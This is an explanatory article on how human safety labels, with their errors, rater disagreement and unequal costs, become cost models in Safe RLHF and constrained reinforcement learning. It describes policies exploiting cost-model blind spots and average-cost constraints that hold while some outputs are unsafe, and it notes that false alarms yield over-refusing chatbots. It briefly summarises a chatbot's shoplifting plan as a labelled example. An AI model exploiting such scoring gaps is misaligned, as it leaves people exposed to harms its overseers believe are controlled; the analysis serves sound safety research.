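# Label noise, rater disagreement and unequal error costs in human safety labels

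## How human safety labels become a cost function

A safety label is a human judgement that a piece of behaviour by an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer, a robot's action or an autonomous car's whole drive, is safe or unsafe. Developers collect these labels in bulk and use them to train a second model, the cost model, which scores how unsafe any new behaviour is. Training then rewards the AI system for being useful, provided that this score, its cost, stays low. The labels stand in for a written definition of harm, which nobody has managed to write for most real tasks. They are an imperfect substitute because raters make mistakes and disagree about what counts as unsafe. The mistakes also differ in severity, since letting an unsafe answer through usually does more damage than blocking a harmless one.

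### One question and two kinds of label

The *BeaverTails* paper (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a collection of more than 330,000 labelled question-answer pairs, gives the example of a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The chatbot Alpaca-7B answered with a plan to choose the items beforehand, distract the employees, dress inconspicuously and prepare an escape route. A version with safety training answered that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences.

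In the BeaverTails procedure, a rater first reads the question and answer together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, including theft. The rater labels the answer "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category, so the plan is unsafe and the refusal is safe. In a second stage, the rater ranks the answers to the same question by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The refusal ranks as safer than the plan, and this ranking is a comparative label.

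Here the two kinds of label agree. But if the second answer had been a vaguer plan for theft, a rater could still have ranked it as safer, even though both answers were unsafe. This happens often in practice. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) released a successor to BeaverTails with 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge answers from that collection, and it classed 82.2% of the "chosen" answers, the safer ones of their pairs, as unsafe. The exact figure depends on the judge and the policy it applied, but training a chatbot to treat the safer answers as safe will teach it a good deal of harmful behaviour.

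The two labels are also not fully independent. BeaverTails requires every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, so a mistake in the first stage carries over into the ranking unless the rater flags it for the research team to correct.

### The cost budget

The usual frame for turning such judgements into a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem in which an agent maximises reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set it out in its standard form. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. That choice brings a cost, $c(s_t,a_t)$, as well as a reward, $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the next state depends on the present state and the action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The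 agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, and the task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b,$$

where $b$ is the cost budget. For a car, $c$ might be 1 whenever it leaves its lane and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot the problem shrinks to a single step: the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and one cost arrives at the end.

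*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that the budget limits the average cost over episodes. A single episode can therefore far exceed it. With a budget of 0.1 per drive, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 on every drive passes, and so does one that incurs no cost on 99 drives and a cost of 10 on the hundredth.

In the textbook problem, the cost function $c$ is given. Li and colleagues treat the harder case, in which the cost function and the budget are both unknown and must be inferred from labels. A cost model then replaces $c$.

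### The Safe RLHF loss

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this frame to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of answers and then tunes a chatbot to score well on that model. The ordinary version rolls everything people like into one score. Dai and colleagues trained two models instead: a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, and a cost model $C$ on both kinds of safety label. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the cost model's training loss is

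$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the data. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The answer $y_w$ is the one that the rater ranked as *more* harmful, so the "winner" of the comparison is the worse answer. The sign $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for an answer labelled safe.

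The first term, the pairwise term, follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one item over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. The loss falls as the more harmful answer's score rises above the other's. The other two terms, the sign terms, push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues justify the sign terms by imagining a virtual answer that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a score of zero. A yes-or-no label then works as a comparison between the real answer and the virtual one. Li and colleagues use the same method for robots, with a hypothetical trajectory whose true cost equals the budget.

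Suppose the cost model scores the plan in the grocery-store pair at 2 and the refusal at −1. The pairwise term then adds 0.05 to the loss, and the sign terms add 0.13 for the plan and 0.31 for the refusal. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the pairwise term unchanged, because the difference between them is the same, but it puts the refusal at 4, on the unsafe side, and raises its sign term to about 4.02. The model therefore cannot learn the boundary between safe and unsafe from comparisons alone. If a rater had mistakenly labelled the plan safe, its sign term at the original scores would be 2.13 instead of 0.13, and training would push the score of a real hazard down towards the safe side.

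At least one later method omits the sign terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model with only the Bradley-Terry loss but still counts answers with costs above zero as harmful. That loss depends only on differences between costs, so human judgements that an answer is safe do not set the zero point.

The chatbot appears to gain from having both kinds of label. In an experiment that Ji and colleagues report for BeaverTails, GPT-4 compared tuned chatbots with the original Alpaca-7B. Safe RLHF won on harmlessness in 82.57% of comparisons. When classifiers for the 14 harm categories replaced the cost model, the better of two variants won 64.50%. The test covers one small chatbot with an AI judge, but the gap is wide. Training only on yes-or-no labels gives a classifier little basis for ranking two unsafe answers, and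 a policy needs that ranking while it is still improving.

There remains the constraint. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as $C(y,x)\le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$, which reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee. They replaced it with a condition on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0.$$

The offset $d$ is a setting that the developers choose. A positive $d$ demands an average score of $-d$ or lower, and so buys some distance from the boundary. Over three rounds of training Dai and colleagues set the threshold $-d$ to 0, −3 and −3. On the Bradley-Terry reading, an answer with a score of −3 has about a 5% chance of counting as unsafe. But nine answers at −4 and one at +6 also average −3, so the constraint can hold while a tenth of the answers are firmly on the wrong side. (Later papers, among them *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), write the condition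 as $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$, where a larger $d$ means more permission, not less.)

Training enforces the condition through a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%. Crowdworkers also judged these answers, so the percentages would not include any harms that both they and the raters of the training data overlooked.

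The constraint applies to an average of scores, so the size of each score matters as well as its sign. Li and colleagues point out that a cost model could rank every trajectory correctly and put each on the right side of zero, yet still underestimate the average cost if it scores rare disasters too close to everything else.

Recent papers still use this construction. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same objective and lists several successors, one of which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm scores from the cost model that Dai and colleagues released.

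### When the policy trains against the cost model

A cost model's errors matter more than a classifier's errors on a test set, because training optimises the policy against the cost model and so moves the policy towards behaviour that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. A test set is fixed, and each wrong item in it counts once.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has two actions and a cost budget of zero. The safe action earns nothing, while the unsafe one earns more but has a true cost of 1. The hazard is rare and never appeared in the training data, so the cost model predicts zero cost for both actions, and the agent takes the unsafe one. Feedback on the real cost then raises the penalty multiplier without limit, but the policy does not change because the penalty depends on predicted cost, which is the same for both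 actions.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues estimate the average cost from the cost model's own outputs, so a hazard that the model scores as safe does not raise the multiplier $\lambda$. They gathered fresh human labels on the newest chatbot's answers before each round, which protects the method. The cost model matched the crowdworkers' yes-or-no labels on 95.62% of test answers in the first round and on about 85% in the next two. Those figures do not show whether a policy would learn to produce the answers that the cost model misclassified.

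### Errors, agreement and calibration

The examples below use an invented batch of 1,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them truly unsafe.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are truly unsafe | 50 of 1,000: 5% |
| Miss (false negative) | An unsafe item labelled or classified as safe | A rater passes 10 of the 50 unsafe answers: miss rate μ = 0.20 |
| False alarm (false positive) | A safe item labelled or classified as unsafe | The rater flags 19 of the 950 safe answers: false-alarm rate ν = 0.02 |
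| Raw agreement | Share of items on which two raters give the same label | 980 of 1,000: 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Two raters flag 50 answers each, 40 of them in common: (0.98 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.79 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement) | The same two raters: 1 − 0.020 ÷ 0.095 = 0.79 |
| Calibration | Match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 200 answers with a predicted 0.1 chance of being unsafe, 20 are unsafe |

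Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each of two raters uses each label. Alpha estimates it from the pooled labels of all raters, and it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. In a worked example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095. The logistic function turns a Safe RLHF score into a probability that the answer is unsafe. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.1, and the model is calibrated at that score if a tenth of the answers that receive it are unsafe.

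Misses and false alarms are labeling errors relative to the truth. The agreement statistics only compare raters with each other, so two raters with the same misconception can agree perfectly while missing the same hazards.

Raw agreement is especially weak evidence when hazards are rare. If two raters each flag 25 of 1,000 answers, with no answer in common, they agree on the other 950, or 95%, without agreeing on a single hazard. Chance agreement is 95.1%, so kappa is about −0.03. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with real data, in which two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs ruled out breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18, and agreement on the rare verdict "no" was 22%. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that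 the two verdicts were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

That jump is also a reason not to rely on kappa alone. Two competent raters who rightly pass nearly everything can get a low kappa, a criticism that *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* repeats. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, recommend the B-statistic instead. But it is 0.895 in their own example of two raters who agree on 90% of items and never on the rarer verdict. Such a high value would be falsely reassuring for safety labels. Agreement on the unsafe class alone is more informative. It is twice the number of items that both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags, and it is zero in the 95% example.

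### Three separate difficulties

None of these statistics show why raters disagree, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Some labels are mistakes in cases that the rule settles, perhaps because the rater skimmed a long answer. Checking can catch these. Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidates against an answer key and kept 70. They then accepted a batch of labels only if at least 90% of a sample matched the research team's own judgement, so up to one in ten sampled labels could still differ.

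Other cases have no agreed answer. Suppose the chatbot had answered the grocery-store question with a neutral account of how shops detect theft. One careful rater would see public information, another would see help for a thief, and neither would change their mind on a second reading. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that when answers from PKU-SafeRLHF were relabelled under a different rulebook, the labels that flipped were mostly on borderline answers like this one, which presented harm-relevant facts neutrally. It would be odd to call the old labels errors, since they followed a different rule.

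Some errors would do more harm than others even if every label were correct and undisputed, because a cost model will always get some items wrong. A miss gives someone a plan for theft, or something far worse. A false alarm withholds a useful answer, and enough of them make a chatbot that refuses ordinary requests. Misses also vary in severity. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues graded harm on three levels, from minor harm that people recover from without outside help to severe harm that calls for national or international resources. The sign terms in the Safe RLHF loss record both an insult and a mass poisoning as +1, and they give a wrong "safe" the same weight as a wrong "unsafe". The comparisons can still push the more harmful answer's score higher, and a positive $d$ adds caution overall, but neither specifies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

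## Theory of errors in yes-or-no safety labels

The theory of label noise assumes that every item has one true label, safe or unsafe, which a rater reports correctly or incorrectly. Some items do not fit this assumption. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a chatbot conversation that 61 of 104 raters called unsafe and 35 called safe, a split that is hard to attribute to carelessness. The assumption is reasonable when the labelling rule settles whether an item is safe, and the theory then predicts how raters' mistakes distort a cost model and what is needed to correct the distortion.

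### From one error rate to many

In the simplest model, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, each label is flipped independently with the same probability τ. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives that an item whose features give it a probability $p$ of being truly unsafe will be labelled "unsafe" with probability $(1-2\tau)p+\tau$. With τ = 0.1, a $p$ of 0.9 becomes 0.82, a $p$ of 0.1 becomes 0.18, and a $p$ of 0.5 stays the same. As long as τ is below 0.5, probabilities move towards one half but never cross it. Given enough data, a classifier with a threshold of one half would therefore make the same decisions whether it was trained on noisy or clean labels.

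Raters' mistakes are rarely so symmetrical. Someone who skims long answers will miss hazards without raising more false alarms, and someone who fears a reprimand for missing a hazard will do the reverse. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, used a model with a separate rate for each class, here the miss rate μ and the false-alarm rate ν. An "unsafe" label can then arise in two ways. Either the item is unsafe and the rater catches it, which has probability $(1-\mu)p$, or the item is safe and the rater raises a false alarm, which has probability $\nu(1-p)$. Since $p$ is P(unsafe), adding the two gives

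$$P(\text{labelled unsafe}) = (1-\mu)p + \nu(1-p) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{unsafe}) + \nu.$$

Suppose μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.01. A cost model that predicted the labels perfectly would give a certain hazard a probability of 0.80, and an item with a 50% chance of being a hazard a probability of 0.405. Its predictions would be calibrated to the labels but too low for almost all dangerous items. The model would still rank items correctly, because the noisy probability rises with the true one whenever μ + ν is below 1. However, a fixed decision threshold would correspond to a different true probability than it would with error-free labels.

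Both rates are averages over very different items. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that BeaverTails labels a refusal to help someone hack Amazon as unsafe, while another dataset labels a conversation in which a chatbot gives instructions for drugging a person in a bar as harmless. A more realistic model therefore lets the rates depend on the item $x$, as μ(x) and ν(x). The miss rate might be near zero for an overt threat and above one half for a wrong dose in fluent medical advice.

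The relation between noisy and clean probabilities still holds for each item, but it no longer preserves the order of the items. Suppose a subtle answer has a 0.9 chance of being unsafe and raters miss this kind of hazard 60% of the time, while a cruder answer has a 0.5 chance and a miss rate of 10%. With no false alarms, raters flag the subtle answer with probability 0.36 and the crude one with probability 0.45. A cost model that learned these labels perfectly would score the subtle answer as safer, even though it is more likely to be unsafe.

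Varying rates are also much harder to estimate. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that they require estimating a set of functions over all possible items, which may have tens of thousands of dimensions or more, instead of a handful of constants. There is evidence that real error rates do vary from item to item. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, introduced human errors into existing text datasets and found them harder to detect than artificial flips. Experiments that corrupt safety labels at random therefore probably overestimate how well a method will cope with real raters.

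### Small error rates and rare hazards

Even the model with two constant rates gives an awkward result when hazards are rare. An example is a set of 100,000 items with a base rate of 2%, labeled by raters with μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.01.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Truly safe | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

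The raters get 98.6% of the labels right, but they miss 400 of the 2,000 unsafe items, and 980 (38%) of the 2,580 items they call unsafe are safe. They correctly flag 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flag only 1% of safe ones, but the 1% applies to 98,000 items. If half of the items were unsafe, the same raters would produce 500 false alarms among 40,500 "unsafe" labels, or about 1%. If only 0.2% were unsafe, 86% of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong.

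A reviewer checking labels by hand will find a false alarm in every two or three items labelled unsafe, but has to read about 240 items labelled safe to find one miss. Checking therefore tends to correct false alarms, the less harmful error, unless somebody deliberately sets aside time to look for misses. The overall error rate does not distinguish between the two. It is 1.38% here, and it would be the same if the raters had raised no false alarms and missed 1,380 of the 2,000 hazards.

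*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports real counts with the same pattern. An AI judge and a human annotator both assessed 855 responses from a language model. The judge flagged 79 of the 83 responses that the human called unsafe, and 35 of the 772 that the human called safe. Agreement was about 95%, yet 31% of the judge's flags were false alarms by the human's standard. The human called about one response in ten unsafe. If only 2% of responses were unsafe and the judge kept the same error rates, about 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

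### Correcting the loss

If μ and ν are known, training can allow for them. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with one whose average over the raters' mistakes equals the loss on the true label. For a given score from the cost model, write $\ell_U$ for the ordinary loss when the label is "unsafe" and $\ell_S$ for the loss when it is "safe". The corrected losses $\tilde\ell_U$ and $\tilde\ell_S$ have to satisfy one equation for truly unsafe items and one for truly safe items:

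$$(1-\mu)\,\tilde\ell_U + \mu\,\tilde\ell_S = \ell_U, \qquad \nu\,\tilde\ell_U + (1-\nu)\,\tilde\ell_S = \ell_S.$$

The left-hand sides are the average corrected losses, given how often raters label each kind of item each way. Solving the pair gives

$$\tilde\ell_U = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_U - \mu\,\ell_S}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_S = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_S - \nu\,\ell_U}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

For the grocery-store plan, the sign term of the Safe RLHF loss was 0.13 with the label "unsafe" and 2.13 with the mistaken label "safe". With μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.01, the corrected losses are −0.38 and 2.15. Four raters in five catch the hazard, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.38) + 0.2 × 2.15, or 0.13 after rounding. This equals the uncorrected loss a perfect rater would have produced. The correction rewards a high score more strongly when a rater flags the item, to make up for the missing flags.

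The denominator shows why μ + ν must be below 1. If the sum is 1, then 1 − μ = ν, so raters flag unsafe items as often as safe ones. The labels then carry no information, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is above 1, raters flag safe items more often than unsafe ones. Someone who knew the rates could still use these labels by reversing them, but no one could tell from the labels alone that this was necessary. The condition restricts only the sum, so raters who miss 60% of hazards and raise few false alarms easily satisfy it.

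As the sum approaches 1, the correction stays right on average but becomes very noisy. Subtracting one corrected loss from the other gives

$$\tilde\ell_S - \tilde\ell_U = \frac{\ell_S-\ell_U}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

so a single changed label moves the corrected loss by that much. For a truly unsafe item the variance is

$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(\frac{\ell_S-\ell_U}{1-\mu-\nu}\right)^2.$$

The correction multiplies the variance of the ordinary loss by $1/(1-\mu-\nu)^2$. That factor is 1.6 for μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.01, and 100 for μ = 0.60 and ν = 0.30. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove grows with $1/(1-\mu-\nu)$ and shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of labels. If $1-\mu-\nu$ halves, keeping the same bound therefore takes about four times as many labels.

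Their experiments fit this. On a dataset of 270 heart patients, the corrected logistic loss gave 83% accuracy when 20% of the labels in each class were wrong. At 40% it gave 57%, barely better than the 56% from always guessing the more common class. Their methods did much better at 40% noise on other datasets. On one artificial dataset, a version that weights the two kinds of label differently was over 88% accurate at that noise level, compared with 90.8% with clean labels.

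The corrected loss can be negative, and for the logistic loss it falls without limit as the score of an item labelled unsafe rises. A large network that can memorise individual labels could reduce its loss this way without learning anything about hazards. The guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues covers models with limited capacity relative to the amount of data.

*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that no non-trivial loss chosen without knowing the noise rates can tolerate label errors for every pair of rates that sum to less than 1. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) generalises the correction to rates that vary by item, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend the theory to measures that weigh the two kinds of error differently. These methods all still depend on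 the noise rates or on some substitute for them.

How much harm does a wrong rate do? Natarajan and colleagues deliberately misstated the rates by 0.1 to 0.4 on six standard datasets and found that accuracy usually changed little. But the smaller class made up at least 29% of each of those datasets. With rare hazards, small errors in ν have large effects. In the batch of 100,000, raters flag 2.58% of items, and inverting the relation between noisy and clean probabilities recovers the base rate:

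$$\frac{0.0258-0.01}{1-0.20-0.01}=0.02.$$

Assuming that ν is 0.02 gives an estimated base rate of 0.7%, while assuming that it is zero gives 3.2%. At ν = 0.03, the estimate is negative. An error of one or two percentage points in ν would barely affect the estimate on a balanced dataset, but here it can account for most of the estimated hazards.

### Why the labels do not reveal the rates

In general, μ and ν cannot be estimated from the labels when each item has only one. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example that applies directly to safety labels. In safety terms, raters call a certain kind of item unsafe 70% of the time. Perhaps every such item is unsafe and raters miss 30% of them. Or perhaps 70% are unsafe, and raters miss 10% of those and wrongly flag 23.3% of the rest. Both explanations predict a flag rate of 0.70, so collecting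 more items with one label each cannot show which is correct.

The same ambiguity affects the batch of 100,000. A base rate of 1% with μ = 0.202 and ν = 0.018 also produces 2,580 "unsafe" labels, and so does a base rate of 2.58% with perfect raters.

Identifying the error rates requires something from outside the data, and the weakest such addition is an assumption. If the error rates are constant and the data include some items that are certainly unsafe and some that are certainly safe, known as anchor points, raters will flag the unsafe ones with probability 1 − μ, the highest flag rate in the data, and the safe ones with probability ν, the lowest. This method fails if the error rates vary between items, because a low flag rate could then mean either safe items or subtle hazards. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) states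 more generally that the data cannot identify the error rates without some constraint on how they vary.

**Repeated labels** help more. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per item are both sufficient and necessary, provided that the labels carry some information and share the same error rates. Two are too few because there are three unknowns: the probability that the item is unsafe, μ and ν. Two interchangeable labels give only two independent facts, how often both raters flag the item and how often exactly one does. A third label adds the missing fact. This still leaves a second solution in which "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped, but the assumption that μ + ν is below 1 rules it out. The proof also assumes that the full distribution of labels is known. In practice each item gets only three labels, so the estimate still has to pool similar items.

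Independence, the hardest condition to meet, means that once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. The three-label result in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) requires the same condition. Raters who have read the same ambiguous instructions will often violate it. Adding labels from AI models does not easily solve the problem, since Liu and colleagues warn that labels from similarly trained models are likely to depend on one another.

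Collecting repeated judgements is also expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten judgements for each of about two million comments, in seven categories at 1.5 cents per judgement, would have cost roughly two million dollars. They instead use the labels on an item's two nearest neighbours as a second and third label for the item itself, which assumes that very similar texts share a true label. With this method they detected errors in 6.96% of labels in their BeaverTails data, 4.46% in the Safe RLHF data and 15.11% in Anthropic's harmlessness data. The average over 11 datasets was 6.16%.

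People did not check all of these detections, so the figures are estimates of the error rate, not counts of confirmed mistakes. The method also assumes that neighbours share a true label, which holds less often when the measure of similarity is learned from noisy labels. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which more than 99% of items shared a true label with their two nearest neighbours when the measure was learned from clean labels, but only around 80% did when it was learned from noisy ones. And if raters miss a whole family of similar hazards, the neighbours' labels will all agree and the method will not detect the errors. I expect the estimates to be least reliable for these systematic misses.

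A small clean set, in which experts establish the true labels, avoids these assumptions because it shows directly how many hazards the ordinary raters passed and how many safe items they flagged. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to estimate error rates that vary by item. Again, the rarity of hazards makes precise estimates difficult. An audit of 1,000 random items from the batch of 100,000 would contain about 20 hazards, of which the raters would have missed about four. The estimated miss rate μ would then be 0.20, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.42. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would require about 250 hazards, and so more than 12,000 audited items. Planting known hazards among the raters' ordinary work takes less work, but it measures the miss rate only for the kinds of hazard that somebody thought to plant.

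### Separate error rates for each rater

Repeated labels also let us drop the assumption that all raters are equally good. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for this. They designed it for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater assigns each label to items of each true class. With two classes, this means each rater has their own μ and ν. The model again assumes that raters err independently given the true label.

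Expectation maximisation estimates the matrices and the true labels together. The expectation step, or E-step, uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe. The maximisation step, or M-step, uses those probabilities to recalculate the base rate and each rater's error rates. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

Suppose raters A, B and C each label the same 1,000 answers. The procedure starts from a base rate of 5% and gives every rater μ = 0.20 and ν = 0.02.

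| Labels | Number of answers | Probability of being unsafe after the first E-step |
|---|---|---|
| All three say unsafe | 30 | over 0.999 |
| A and B say unsafe, C says safe | 20 | 0.945 |
| A and B say safe, C says unsafe | 20 | 0.081 |
| All three say safe | 930 | 0.0004 |

Suppose 5% of answers are unsafe, and raters A, B and C each independently flag 80% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones. The probability that an answer is unsafe and only C passes it is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The probability that an answer is safe and only C passes it is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.00037. An answer that only C passed is therefore unsafe with probability 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.00037) = 0.945.

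The M-step then adds up these probabilities to get an expected 50.9 unsafe answers. C passed 19.3 of them, so C's estimated miss rate rises from 0.20 to 0.38. A and B each passed 2.0, and their estimated miss rates fall to 0.04. The next E-step uses the new rates, and the probability that an answer is unsafe when only C flagged it drops from 8% to about 0.3%.

If A and B really are the better raters, this method improves on counting votes. But it estimates rater quality only from agreement. If A and B miss the same kinds of hazard, the 20 answers that C alone flagged may all be hazardous, and the method will treat them as false alarms with growing confidence. Raters do make shared mistakes in safety labelling. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found raters judging a whole conversation when the task was to judge only the chatbot's last response.

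Labels from only two raters cannot determine both the raters' error rates and the base rate. There are five unknowns (two error rates for each rater, plus the base rate), but the labels supply only three independent frequencies, so outside information is needed. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI classifiers of code comments. Its outside information came from 400 human labels, which set the starting values, and from priors that favour accurate classifiers.

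The model also treats every item of a given class as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it with GLAD, a model that gives each item a difficulty and each rater an ability. But GLAD assumes symmetrical errors, so it cannot represent a rater who misses many hazards and raises few false alarms. A model of safety labels needs both item difficulty and separate error rates, since subtle hazards are harder to spot and raters miss hazards and raise false alarms at different rates.

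### Labels that err only towards caution

A labelling procedure can create errors in one direction only. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method for robots and simulated cars. An evaluator watches a trajectory and labels segments of it, calling a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point. Every state in the segment inherits that label, so any safe states in an unsafe segment are wrongly labelled unsafe.

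If the evaluator makes no errors, an unsafe state appears only in segments labelled unsafe, so its label is always right and μ is zero. A safe state gets a wrong label whenever it shares a segment with an unsafe one, so the false-alarm rate varies from state to state. For example, a stretch of road just before a dangerous bend gets many more false alarms than a quiet street.

RLSF estimates the probability that a state is safe as the share of its labels that are "safe". The learned cost is 1 if that share is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the stretch before the bend appears in six unsafe segments and four safe ones, it gets a learned cost of 1 even though it is safe. Chirra and colleagues show that, for any policy, the learned total cost exceeds the true total cost by the expected discounted number of visits to safe states wrongly marked as unsafe. Because this excess cannot be negative,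 the learned total cost is an upper bound on the true one, and a policy that keeps the learned cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it.

The proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state and that the evaluator never passes a segment containing an unsafe state. Once the evaluator can miss a hazard, the difference has two parts:

$$\text{learned cost} - \text{true cost} = F - M.$$

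Here $F$ is the expected discounted number of visits to safe states that the learned cost marks as unsafe, and $M$ is the same quantity for unsafe states that it marks as safe. The guarantee depends on $M$ being zero.

A single missed hazard can let a policy violate the safety constraint in every episode while appearing to satisfy it. Suppose an unsafe state appears once in the labelled data, in a segment that the evaluator mistakenly labels safe. The state's only label is then "safe", so its learned cost is 0. If a policy enters this state at the start of every episode and otherwise behaves perfectly, its learned cost is 0, which meets a budget of zero, but its true cost is 1.

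More labels protect against missed hazards if the misses are independent. An unsafe state is classified as safe when its "safe" labels equal or outnumber its "unsafe" ones. With a miss rate of 0.20, the chance of this error is 20% for a state that appears once, 10% for one that appears three times and 6% for one that appears five times. But if the evaluator misses a particular hazard more than half the time, more labels make the error more likely.

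Chirra and colleagues argue that underestimated costs tend to correct themselves, because the policy visits the affected states and receives new feedback. Overestimated costs persist, because the policy avoids those states and never gets the labels that would show they are safe. The first claim is reasonable if the evaluator notices the hazard the second time. However, RLSF weakens it by showing the evaluator only trajectories with enough states that have not appeared in earlier feedback, which saves labelling effort. A policy that keeps visiting the same states, including a missed hazard, may get no further labels on that hazard.

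The overestimation lowers returns even when the evaluator is perfect. In a simulated task called Car Circle, where each label covered a whole episode, RLSF earned an average return of 9.37, while the best run of an agent that knew the true cost earned 14.34. Comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the gap somewhat. To offset the overestimate, Chirra and colleagues tried raising the budget from $c_{\max}$ to $c_{\max}+\delta$. Larger values of δ improved performance in that task, but the safety guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance. Missed hazards shrink the overestimate and can make it negative, in which case even the original budget is too high. The experiments could not reveal this problem because all the feedback came from a script with access to the true cost. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often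 noisy and propose trials with human evaluators.

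## Theory of errors in comparisons of which behaviour is safer

The chance of a mistake in a comparative label depends on the pair of answers being compared. Choosing the safer answer is easy when one is a plan for theft and the other is a refusal, but close to guesswork when both are vague plans for theft.

### Bradley-Terry as a model of mistakes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which supplies the pairwise term of the Safe RLHF loss, raters make fewer mistakes as the gap between the two answers' costs grows. Let Δ be the true cost of the more harmful answer minus the true cost of the other. The rater correctly picks the more harmful answer with probability σ(Δ), so the mistake rate is 1 − σ(Δ). This rate is 50% when the costs are equal, 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at a gap of 2 and 1.8% at a gap of 4.

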